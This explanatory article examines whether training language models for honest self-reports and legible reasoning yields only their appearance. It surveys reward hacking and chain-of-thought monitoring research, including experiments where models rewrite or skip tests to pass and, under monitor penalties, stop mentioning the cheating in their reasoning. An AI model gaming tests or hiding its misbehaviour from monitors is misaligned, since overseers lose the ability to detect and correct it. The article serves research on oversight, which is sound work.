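# When training AI for honesty and legibility produces only the appearance of them

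## The behaviours overseers train for, and how they are scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, produce more text and code than people can review line by line. Developers therefore train them to help the people who supervise them by explaining answers in a form readers can check, reasoning in plain words before acting, and admitting errors and rule-breaking when asked. Together, these can be called oversight-friendly behaviour.

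Evaluators can reward only what they see, and they see a model's explanation or admission but seldom the conduct behind it. A model that has learned to sound honest can therefore earn the same reward as one that has become honest. Experiments can test which of the two a given kind of training produces.

### How reward changes a model

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which assign a probability to every token (fragment of text) that could come next. Developers first fit the parameters by training the model to predict the next token in a vast body of human writing. They later use reinforcement learning, which works on whole responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a loop in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens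 of the better responses more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch of responses.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers, gives concrete numbers. For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and one training step covered 32 questions. The algorithm then compared every response with the others in its group:

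advantage = (reward of this response − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that four of the 16 responses to a maths problem are correct and earn 1, while the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. The formula uses only the rewards, so a correct answer reached by a lucky guess gets the same advantage as one reached by a sound proof.

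The judge can be a simple rule, such as a comparison with the known answer or a set of tests that a program must pass. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so developers usually score responses to them with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which responses an evaluator would prefer. DeepSeek trained one on 66,000 pairs of responses ranked by another of its models. The textbook calls this kind of reward "at best a proxy objective", and a model in training can find responses that score well on the proxy without meeting the objective. Reward hacking means earning the reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. DeepSeek did not use reward models for its reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen models exploit them during large-scale training.

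Rules can have the same problem. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes an OpenAI model that had to make a program pass its tests. The model found a command that stopped execution before all the tests had run. Since this earned the reward, training reinforced it, and the trick spread to nearly every coding task in the training run.

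### What developers want from each behaviour

When a model can solve problems that its overseers cannot, they need explanations that still let them find its mistakes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, compare this with the written opinions that courts must produce to justify their decisions. They also found that a model trained only to get grade-school maths right wrote solutions that people under time pressure had trouble evaluating. Training for checkability kept the solutions readable but lost some accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid that loss by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in checkable form. A checkable explanation only has to let the reader tell right answers from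 wrong ones, so it need not describe how the model found its answer.

With chains of thought, overseers are interested in the model's process, because a chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it acts or answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why reading this text might expose misbehaviour. The first is necessity, since in the standard architecture a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text, the only working memory the model has for it. The second is propensity, since models often think aloud even when they don't need to, and have written things like "Let's hack" before hacking.

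This kind of candour has mostly arisen without anyone rewarding it. The judge usually scores only the final answer, which puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good. Korbak and colleagues list ways this could change. Developers might score the reasoning directly, for brevity, style or inoffensive content. Training the answer to please the judge may also change the reasoning, since the same parameters produce both. In *DeepSeek-R1*, some rewards already applied to the reasoning. The helpfulness judge scored only the final summary, but the safety judge assessed the reasoning as well, and another reward was based on the proportion of words in the intended language. The language reward made the reasoning more readable and slightly reduced performance, but it did not measure whether the reasoning had anything to do with the answer.

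A self-report is a model's statement about its own conduct, aims or knowledge, given when someone asks. Developers want honest self-reports because the model may have information about its own work that an outsider would have to search for. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a form of self-report that they train at OpenAI. After its main answer, the model writes a confession that lists what a good answer should have achieved and states whether this one did. The confession is rewarded only for honesty, so a model that cheated keeps any reward from cheating and can earn a second for admitting it. They value confessions partly as a safeguard, because confessions can work even for models that write no chain of thought. They concede that a model might answer its overseers' questions honestly but not disclose what they did not think to ask about.

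### Faithful, legible, monitorable

Researchers have used these words loosely and in conflicting ways. The most useful definitions come from Baker and colleagues, who tie each word to a specific property of the model's output, such as whether code cheats its tests.

A chain of thought is *faithful* with respect to a property if it contains all the information relevant to predicting that property. It is then a sufficient statistic, meaning that looking further into the model would not improve the prediction. A monitor is a person or model that reads the chain of thought to detect misbehaviour. The chain of thought is *legible* to a monitor if that monitor can take in the information, and *monitorable* to the extent that the monitor can use it to predict the property. Monitorability therefore requires both faithfulness and legibility.

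In their example, a model compares two job candidates, finds Sally better qualified, and recommends Tim because it will not hire women. A monitor has to determine whether the decision was sexist. If the chain of thought lists Tim's supposed merits in clear English and omits the real reason, it is legible but unfaithful. If the model instead writes the real reason in French and the monitor reads only English, the chain of thought is faithful but illegible. A bilingual monitor would catch the sexism at once.

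Under an older, stricter usage, a text is faithful only if it represents the model's actual reasoning process. Baker and colleagues object that no text could represent all of that process, and that nobody knows how to establish what the process was. The definition based on prediction has the advantage that researchers can test it. If a monitor predicts the property accurately, the text must be faithful and legible to that monitor. But if every available monitor fails, the information may be missing, or it may be in a form that none of them can read.

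Readability scores do not show whether a chain of thought is faithful. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a model grade chains of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage, which is whether the text contains every step a reader needs to reach the same answer. Encoding a text in a cipher ruined its legibility score, and deleting steps lowered coverage while often leaving legibility high. But a text can contain a complete route to the answer that the model did not take, and Emmons and colleagues state that they are not measuring faithfulness. Their rubric for multiple-choice questions also gives full coverage to any chain of thought in which the model says it guessed at random. They warn that a model could exploit this by reasoning badly and then claiming to have guessed, and they advise checking that such claims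 stay rare.

A closer measure of faithfulness is whether the chain of thought helps predict what the model will do next. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) showed a predictor model a question and the tested model's answer, with and without the chain of thought, and asked it to guess the tested model's answer to a similar question. Their score is the gain in accuracy from seeing the chain of thought, divided by the largest gain possible. If the predictor is right 60% of the time without the chain of thought and 72% with it, the gain is 12 of a possible 40 points, so the score is 30%. They then trained three models with rewards that favoured shorter reasoning. The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but monitors could still mostly tell when a biasing cue had swayed an answer. A result about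 monitorability therefore cannot simply be treated as a result about faithfulness in their sense.

### Counting what a monitor catches

Take 100 attempts at coding tasks, with invented numbers, where a separate check has established which attempts cheated.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cheated | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Model did not cheat | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

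Recall is the share of actual misbehaviour that the monitor flags, so a monitor that flags 15 of 20 cases has a recall of 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, so flagging 8 of 80 gives a rate of 10%. Confessions are scored the same way, by counting the cases in which the model confesses.

Neither number is worth much alone. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall, and one that flags nothing has no false positives. The g-mean² score combines them. In its simple form, which Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, use, it is recall multiplied by the share of innocent cases that the monitor leaves alone:

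g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate) = 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675

Both lazy monitors score 0, and a monitor that flags at random half the time scores 0.25. Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute, since the monitor that never flags anything is right in 80 of the 100 cases.

Baker and colleagues show why recall matters. On two widespread coding hacks, a monitor given only the model's actions and outputs had a recall of 60%, and the same monitor reached 95% when it was also given the chain of thought. They identified the true cases by searching for telltale strings of code, which worked because they already knew both hacks. A hack that nobody has discovered is not counted among the true cases, so any published recall covers only misbehaviour that someone knew how to find.

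Many experiments study hints instead of cheating. The researcher adds a suggested answer to the question, and the monitor must tell from the chain of thought whether the suggestion changed the model's answer. The researcher can estimate how many answers the hint changed but can't tell which ones. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts give the suggested answer with the hint, and 10 of 100 give it without. If the hint never drives an attempt away from the suggested answer, it caused about 30 of the 40. A monitor that flags 24 of the 40 may then have caught 24 of the 30 real cases (80%) or as few as 14 (47%), with the other ten flags falling on attempts that would have given the suggested answer anyway.

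The usual adjusted g-mean² uses the upper end of that range, so *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) also reports a version that uses the lower end. It cautions that a rise in either version does not by itself show that the monitor catches more of the answers the hint really caused.

### When training has produced only the appearance

These measures make it possible to test whether training has produced only the appearance of honesty or legibility. This has happened if the judge's score rises while how well the text reflects the model's actual behaviour, measured using something the judge did not see, stays the same or gets worse.

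The independent measure differs with the behaviour. For an explanation, it can be whether readers without the answer key still catch the wrong solutions. For a confession, it is the share of known misbehaviour that the model admits and how often it confesses to things it did not do. For a chain of thought about code, Baker and colleagues undid any changes the model had made to the tests and ran the originals. If the program then failed, the model had cheated, regardless of what it had written in its chain of thought.

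In the invented table, the monitor flagged 23 attempts in 100. If developers penalise every attempt it flags, that number might fall to 2 after training. The judge's score would look equally good whether or not the model still cheats. If the separate check finds no cheating left, the training may well have worked. But if the check finds 16 cheating attempts, of which the monitor caught one, recall has dropped from 75% to about 6%. The model cheats somewhat less than before, but its reasoning now rarely reveals the cheating. Baker and colleagues saw this pattern when they penalised incriminating thoughts.

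The independent measure can rise even without a reward for candour. Xiong and colleagues trained two small models with rewards only for correct answers and proper format. Average g-mean² still rose by between 0.06 and 0.17 at its peak in the first 300 steps, depending on the training data. With maths data it then fell by 0.04. An experiment that rewards candour and reports a gain of 0.1 therefore needs a comparison run without that reward.

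Selection alone can produce this pattern, without any intent on the model's part, if attempts with innocuous reasoning happen to earn more reward and training makes similar attempts more common. Deliberate deception would mean that the model has the truth available and writes something else in order to mislead. Some models may do that, and the terms used in the literature tend to suggest it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a short account of the Baker experiments, describes models that learn to "hide their intent".

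A model's reasoning can also become a worse guide to its answers when training never rewarded candour. In one experiment by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, a model predicted diabetes from patient records. Before training, it answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training on maths problems with a target length for the reasoning, it answered yes in about half of the samples for prediabetic patients and a quarter of those for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. The score for how well the reasoning predicted the answers fell from 76.7% to 11.8%, largely because the answers had become erratic.

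## Why selecting for visible honesty can leave hidden misbehaviour in place

When a judge can't tell an honest attempt from one that only looks honest, its score can't steer training towards the honest one. A penalty on visible cheating can therefore leave hidden cheating in place, and sometimes make it more common.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) formalises this problem for training on human feedback. In its model, the evaluator receives only an observation of each state of the world, and different states can produce the same observation. The paper proves that training then rewards the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator. If that behaviour is not actually the best, it makes results look better than they are ("deceptive inflation"), gives up real performance to make a good impression ("overjustification"), or does both.

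### Selection over five rounds

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at coding tasks, of which 800 are clean and 200 are hacks. In 190 of the hacks, the model states in its chain of thought that it is going to hack, and in the other 10 it doesn't. The judge reads the reasoning and discards the 190. That leaves 810 attempts, 10 of them hacks. The share of hacks has dropped from 20% to 1.2%, but the judge can't detect any of the remaining hacks from the reasoning.

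Training continues on what is left. In each round the model writes new attempts, the tests throw out those that fail, and the model learns to reproduce the mix that passed. Suppose that clean attempts pass 40% of the time and hidden hacks always pass. The odds of a hidden hack then grow 2.5-fold each round:

odds after n rounds = (10 ÷ 800) × (1 ÷ 0.4)ⁿ = 0.0125 × 2.5ⁿ

| | All hacks | Hacks the judge can see | Attempts that pass the tests | Genuine solutions |
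|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 19% | 52% | 32% |
| After the discard | 1.2% | 0% | 41% | 40% |
| Round 1 | 3% | 0% | 42% | 39% |
| Round 2 | 7% | 0% | 44% | 37% |
| Round 3 | 16% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| Round 4 | 33% | 0% | 60% | 27% |
| Round 5 | 55% | 0% | 73% | 18% |

Misbehaviour falls at first, then returns undetected. It exceeds its old level in round four, and by round five most attempts are hacks. The developers would see only that the flags dropped to zero and stayed there while the pass rate rose from 41% to 73%.

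Discarding the announced hacks also increases the advantage that hidden ones receive, because a passing attempt is further above the average when fewer attempts pass. At the start, 52% of attempts pass, and the advantage formula from the previous section gives a hidden hack about +0.96 if all the attempts form one group. After the discard, 41% pass and the same hack gets about +1.21. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) point to the same effect in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*: a model that already earns its reward through a detectable hack gains less from an undetectable one.

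Their experiments closely resemble the illustration. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle that required both a solution and the test that checked it. The model could cheat by swapping in a test that always passes, which the monitor always caught, or by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once, which the monitor never caught. Before reinforcement learning, the first hack appeared in 2.0% of attempts and the second in 1.6%. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the first disappeared and the second rose to about 26%. Changing the size of the penalty made no qualitative difference.

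Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on six toy tasks. In one task, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is and earned a bonus for each use of "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor flagged only the first three words, and when flagged answers were penalised, the model settled on "indeed". Across the six tasks, discarding flagged attempts instead of penalising them also left a model whose hacks were nearly all undetectable. They deliberately chose tasks and monitors that produce this outcome, and did not measure how often it happens in practice. Baker and colleagues, however, saw a similar pattern in realistic coding tasks.

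The share of hidden hacks grows because the developer trains on the attempts that the monitor did not flag. A developer who only discards flagged attempts at deployment, and never trains on the rest, still has 1.2% hidden hacks, but that share does not grow. Baker and colleagues distinguish between these two uses of a monitor. Any monitor with a recall below 100% misses some bad behaviour. Reinforcement learning can then shift the balance between the remaining good and bad behaviour towards whichever is easier to learn or earns more reward.

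*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* retells an example in which the researcher Matt MacDermott applies similar reasoning to whole models. Suppose that 90% of training methods produce misaligned models, whose aims their developers did not intend, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned models and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so a developer who picks from the models that pass has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. If the developer instead trains every model to pass, and models can easily learn to pass without becoming aligned, the chance stays at about 10%.

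Developers can select slightly for visible honesty even if they don't put the monitor's verdict into the reward. Baker and colleagues used the hacking attempts their monitor flagged to find and fix bugs in their training tasks. If developers fix only the bugs found this way, the hacks the monitor misses keep earning reward. The team found no evidence of this effect but considered it possible.

### What stops hidden hacks from spreading

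Training can't reinforce a hidden hack that the model never produces. If the model does produce one, rarity alone mostly delays its spread. At 2.5-fold growth per round, a hack that starts at one attempt in 100,000 makes up more than half of all attempts after 13 rounds, provided each round has enough attempts to include it. With 1,000 attempts a round, the model would first produce it after about 100 rounds on average.

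Real monitors seem to have blind spots that a model can find early in training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model, which wrote no chain of thought, on coding tasks where it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. One kind of monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In runs with a probe penalty, the model first exploited mistakes that the probe would have made before training. Its activations began to shift away from what the probe detects only after hacking had become dominant.

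Some hacks may have no hidden version, because the model can't do them without planning in writing. The hidden hacks that Baker and colleagues observed were simple, such as rewriting a test so that it passes trivially, and they think complex ones may be much harder to carry out behind innocent-looking reasoning. A hidden version that works badly won't spread either. In the illustration, the odds of one that passes only 20% of the time would halve each round. Baker and colleagues expect these limits to weaken with larger models, which do more computation per token and can leave more unwritten. With enough training, a model might also develop its own planning language that no monitor can read.

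Hidden hacks also spread more slowly when clean attempts pass more often. If clean attempts passed 80% of the time instead of 40%, hidden hacks would need 20 rounds to reach half of all attempts, and if clean attempts always passed, the share would stay at 1.2%. Wong and colleagues tested something similar by varying task difficulty. On problems the model initially solved 20% of the time, all ten runs without a monitor ended in hacking. On an easier set, which the model initially solved 49% of the time, six of ten runs ended in hacking, and it appeared about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easier set changed little, which suggests that the easier problems did more than delay the hacking.

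The illustration also assumes that the monitor always misses the same kind of hack. Suppose instead that it has the same recall before training but misses 5% of hacks at random. The first discard still leaves 10 of the 200 hacks. In the next round, though, the monitor again catches 95% of hacks, so only 5% of them survive, compared with 40% of clean attempts. The odds of a hack therefore fall eightfold each round, and hacks go from 1.2% of attempts to 0.16% and then 0.02%.

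Wong and colleagues compared the two kinds of error. They built artificial monitors by taking the true verdicts and flipping some at random, so that 90% or 70% were right. These matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy at suppressing hacks and preserving performance. With the 90% version, they calculated that an honest attempt had a higher expected reward (about 1.25) than a hack (0.8).

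The real monitors' errors followed patterns. When a language model served as judge, the share of hacks with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature was only weakly correlated with the judge's mistakes, so neither alone explains much of the evasion.

Stopping early would also help. In the illustration, the best time to stop is right after the first discard, and even at round three there are fewer hacks than at the start. But the judge's flags stay at zero throughout, so they can't show when to stop. Baker and colleagues could have chosen when to stop because they had a separate measure of cheating. They expect that developers may not have one as tasks and hacks become more complicated.

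Finally, developers can penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. The usual penalty is based on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Applied to the choice between clean work and hidden hacking, it makes the odds level off instead of growing without limit:

final odds of a hidden hack = 0.0125 × e^(0.6 ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and 0.6 is the difference between the average reward for a hidden hack (1) and for a clean attempt (0.4). The share of hidden hacks settles at about 4% when β is 0.5 and about 83% when β is 0.1. A strong penalty also limits the learning of useful things that training is meant to teach.

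The experimental evidence on KL penalties is mixed. Wong and colleagues used one in all their runs and still saw widespread hacking. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which the research organisation FAR trained models using a lie detector. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When the KL penalty was strong, or the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, they lied less than 25% of the time.

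### Two reporters that give the same answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described a related problem with self-reports before anyone trained models to confess. It imagines a security system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, works out what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video they rate highest. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken it. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form.

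The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The developers train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in cases that people can't follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training could produce. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. In the training cases people believe the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same score. They differ only in cases where people would be fooled, which are the cases the developers wanted a reporter for.

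More labels of the same kind can't favour the direct translator over the human simulator, because each label records what a person concluded from the video and the actions, and the human simulator reproduces exactly that. If people make mistakes, extra labels increase the human simulator's advantage. Suppose they mislabel 20 of 1,000 cases in which the predictor has the facts right. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator, which is the honest reporter, matches 980. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, the gap grows from 20 labels to 200.

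To tell them apart, developers would need cases where people watching the video are wrong and someone else has the right answer. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then supply the labels. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer careful enough to check for every trick a person could devise. Such a reporter would pass these tests and still fail to report tampering that relies on physics no human understands. Giving the operator AI assistants extends the range of tricks, but the predictor may still have learned things that people and their assistants have not.

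Another approach is to favour the direct translator for some reason other than its answers. It might be simpler, since it needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, while the human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts move away from human ones, so the direct translator could end up more complex than the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest for better ideas, which drew 197 proposals. Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary between situations that look identical on camera. A reporter could earn that reward by choosing at random among the stories that fit the video.

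Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. Their analysis therefore doesn't establish what kind of reporter would actually result from training, which they say is not obvious.

A model that has to report its own cheating can earn its reward in the same two ways, by reporting what it did or by reporting what the judge would conclude from the record. For the 190 announced hacks in the illustration, both reports would be "I cheated". For the 10 hidden ones, a judge with no other evidence would reward "I did not cheat". Supporters of confessions reply that telling the truth is usually easier for a model than lying, which would favour honest reporting.

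### How much risk the argument establishes

Taken alone, the selection argument would count against nearly all training. Neel Nanda, who also worked on the Wong experiments, points out in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that every training method optimises some stand-in for the behaviour developers want. Developers already reward answers that look good to a judge, and most researchers accept this. He considers it an empirical question whether rewarding a chain of thought or a pattern of internal activations is more dangerous.

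Nanda adds that training tends to find the easiest way to raise the reward. The monitor has to be very robust if evading it is the only way to do well, but if honest work also does well, evasion only has to be harder than working honestly. The illustration treats announced and hidden hacks as separate groups, but the same parameters produce both, so a penalty on announced hacks might also make hidden ones rarer.

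In a reply to Nanda's post, the researcher Bronson Schoen argues that developers who train on a model's answers can still check its chain of thought, and if they train on that too, they can check its activations. Once they also train on the activations and can no longer see the bad behaviour, they need another detector that training has not compromised to tell whether the behaviour is really gone. Nanda agrees that this matters but thinks there are many kinds of detector, and that breaking one does not necessarily break the others. Researchers still disagree about whether developers should train on such signals at all.

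Wong and colleagues provide some evidence on both points. They compared four language models as judges, all about equally accurate before training. The more capable judges lost less accuracy during training, so testing them beforehand would not have shown how much evasion to expect. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of the other three judges, which were not used in those runs, fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs.

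## Experiments that put training pressure on a model's visible reasoning

If the selection argument holds for chains of thought, penalising reasoning that reveals cheating should leave cheating that the reasoning does not reveal. Baker and colleagues tested this in March 2025 on the same kind of coding tasks that OpenAI used to train its most advanced reasoning models. They first measured how much cheating a monitor caught when its verdict did not affect the reward.

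The monitor was GPT-4o, an older and weaker model than the one it monitored. Two hacks had spread to nearly every task. When the monitor saw only the model's actions and outputs, it caught 40% of attempts to use the first hack and 80% of attempts to use the second. When it could also read the chain of thought, it caught 93% and 97%. Overall recall was 60% without the chain of thought and 95% with it. The chain of thought helped most with the first hack, which was harder to recognise from the code.

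When the monitor could read the chain of thought, about 77% of the attempts it flagged contained one of the two hacks, compared with 81% when it could not, so the extra recall did not come from flagging nearly everything. Some of the other flagged attempts may have contained another kind of cheating. The monitor detected the second hack before the researchers did. It also detected rarer hacks that worked only on a single task, such as placeholder code where the tests checked very little. The researchers came across few hacks that it had missed, though they had not searched systematically.

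### Penalising incriminating reasoning

The researchers trained a less capable agent, a model that works in steps by reading and editing files, to find out what happens when the monitor's verdict does count. In each task, they gave it a small codebase with some failing tests and rewarded it if every test passed. They told it in the prompt not to edit the tests, but nothing prevented it from doing so. They checked for cheating by restoring the original tests. This check misses other kinds of cheating, so the true rates of cheating may have been higher.

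Without a penalty, the agent cheated more and more as training went on, and it wrote about this openly. A GPT-4o monitor that read only the chain of thought had a recall of nearly 100% by the middle of the run. The monitor's recall rose, without any retraining, because the agent's reasoning became more explicit as the cheating spread.

In another run, the agent earned the reward only if it passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor. It cheated less than the first agent and solved more tasks honestly throughout training. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to almost zero. In one example, the chain of thought discusses plausible causes of a bug, and the agent then changes a test so that it always passes.

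The comparison so far is a little unfair to the first agent, because only the second had help from the monitor. The researchers therefore used the monitor to filter the first agent's attempts after training, a procedure called rejection sampling. The agent tried a task up to 32 times, stopping when an attempt passed the monitor.

Early in training, the penalised agent produced honest solutions more often than the filtered agent and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, the penalised agent's cheating began to rise quickly, while the filtered agent's stayed low.

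By the middle of training, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the first agent's attempts at a task. If it flagged 95% of attempts independently, it would reject all 32 only about 19% of the time, so frequent failures suggest that on many tasks the agent announced a hack in almost every attempt. Filtering then leaves the user with no solution, but the developer at least learns that something is wrong.

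The researchers acknowledge that hacks this simple could only work because the monitor saw no actions, which they had withheld to isolate the effect on the reasoning. A monitor that also read the code would have been much more likely to notice a test that always passes. The experiment also used a single monitor with a fixed prompt. It shows that a penalty can produce concealment on realistic tasks, but gives little idea of how often a developer with a better monitor would see concealment.

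In its summary, OpenAI still recommends against strong pressure on chains of thought and urges "extreme caution" even with light pressure. It describes the gain in capability as small.

### When the judge sees only the answer

A model's reasoning can stop revealing bad behaviour even when developers take the obvious precaution of training only against monitors that see its output, not its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, shows this and identifies two mechanisms.

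The first is generalisation. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too.

The second arises because the reasoning comes first and influences the answer. Suppose a model solves a task by a forbidden shortcut in all 16 attempts (the numbers here are invented). The judge reads only the answer and gives a score of 1 if the answer does not mention the shortcut and 0 if it does.

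| Reasoning | Attempts | Answers that leave out the shortcut | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the shortcut | 8 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Does not mention it | 8 | 6 | +0.5 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each attempt has an advantage of +1 or −1. The average advantage is (2 − 6) ÷ 8 = −0.5 for attempts with open reasoning and +0.5 for attempts with silent reasoning. The usual algorithm applies an attempt's advantage to all its tokens, including the reasoning tokens. Training therefore makes silent reasoning more common, even though the judge never read the reasoning and the model used the shortcut in every attempt.

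The two mechanisms call for different remedies. Using separate models to write the reasoning and the answer would stop the first mechanism, which works through shared parameters, but the second would continue as long as both models learned from the same reward. Leaving the reasoning tokens out of the update would stop the second, but the first could continue.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* introduces two mitigations to address the two mechanisms. Compared with regular training, they improved monitorability, task performance, or both, without worsening either. So rewarding good answers does not seem to make this kind of concealment unavoidable. But developers cannot assume that training puts no pressure on the reasoning just because the judge doesn't see it.

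Pressure can also come from a part of training that has no judge. In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*. They trained open models on coding problems that the models could solve less than 2% of the time. The prompt described flaws in the testing system and asked the model not to exploit them. The reward depended on passing the tests and using the right format, and the models learned to exploit the flaws anyway.

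Including a KL penalty in training affected whether the reasoning mentioned the exploit. Olmo-3-32b reasoned about its hacks when trained without the penalty. With the penalty, its reasoning matched its behaviour less well in all three repetitions. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-32b only once in each condition. About 70% of its reasoning failed to match its behaviour even without the penalty, and nearly all of it failed to match with the penalty.

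The explanation they favour is that the KL penalty pulls every token towards what the original model would have written, which is an earnest attempt at the problem. When a model can carry out a hack without first describing it, a sentence about the hack earns no extra reward and adds slightly to the penalty, so training tends to remove the sentence and keep the hack. The penalty made up only about 2–3% of the total training loss.

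When the researchers applied the penalty only to the code and not to the reasoning, the mismatch roughly halved. This supports their explanation but leaves about half of the effect unexplained.

This can happen in a developer's own training only if the tasks contain exploits that the model can use without written planning. The researchers gave three commercial models tasks with known exploits, and the models could almost always come up with the exploit without reasoning. It is not publicly known whether the leading developers use KL penalties in this way.

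In the researchers' separate tests of misaligned behaviour, the models that reasoned openly about their hacks misbehaved about three times as often as those that hacked silently. This may be because a model that reasons its way to a hack learns a more general lesson than one that acquires the hack as a habit. If so, the models that are easiest to monitor could also be the ones whose reward hacking spreads furthest into other behaviour. The researchers used few runs and describe the work as preliminary.

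### When the reward itself is wrong

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, removed both the monitor and the KL penalty from training and varied only the reward for the answer. They trained pairs of initially identical models on the same prompts. In each pair, the control received a reward that matched the instructions, while the other model received a flawed reward for something else. A monitor then read the reasoning of both.

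The experiments used three tasks. In the first, the prompt set a word limit, and the flawed reward favoured responses that exceeded it. In the second, the model had to divide a score between two chatbot responses that people had rated as equally good, one from Google's Gemini and one from Anthropic's Claude. The correct reward favoured an even split, and the flawed one favoured giving 0.9 to Gemini. In the third, the model wrote programs, and it received the flawed reward only if a program passed some of its ten tests and failed others.

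The table gives the range across three open models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. The g-mean² score measures how well the monitor could tell from a model's reasoning which of the two rewards the model was trained with.

| Task | Hack rate, controls | Hack rate, flawed reward | g-mean², flawed reward | g-mean², trained with a description of the flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0% | 100% | 0.30–0.34 | 0.34–0.85 |
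| Scoring two responses | 0% | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 | 0.15–0.44 |
| Programming | 11–15% | 59–67% | 0.01–0.26 | 0.63–0.97 |

The average score under the flawed rewards was 0.17, below the 0.25 expected from random flagging, and the highest was 0.34. A second version of the measure, based on whether the reasoning reveals the hack in a particular attempt, averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.31. Almost all the failures were missed hacks, and the monitor flagged only 18% of the attempts that contained one.

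In the word-limit task, the models mostly reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. When scoring responses, they rarely mentioned that one came from Gemini. In programming, the results varied greatly between runs. In some runs, the model drafted its faulty program in the chain of thought, where the monitor could check it, while in others the chain of thought shrank to a phrase such as "Output code".

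No judge looked at these models' reasoning, so they had no incentive to disguise anything. The same was true of Baker and colleagues' unpenalised agent, which cheated openly. The results probably differ because the coding agent had to work out how to cheat in a codebase it had not seen before, and writing down a plan helped. In Yan and Hewitt's tasks, the flawed reward favoured much the same behaviour in every prompt, so training could build a habit, such as writing at length, directly into the answers without the reasoning having to plan it.

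The scores stayed low throughout training, while hacking went from rare to common. The word "degrades" in the paper's title could suggest that the models started out candid and became less so, but their reasoning never began to mention the hacking.

The failure also occurs when the prompt and the reward don't contradict each other. Yan and Hewitt repeated the word-limit task without stating a limit, so long answers no longer broke any instruction. The models still learned to write long answers, and average monitorability was slightly lower than before.

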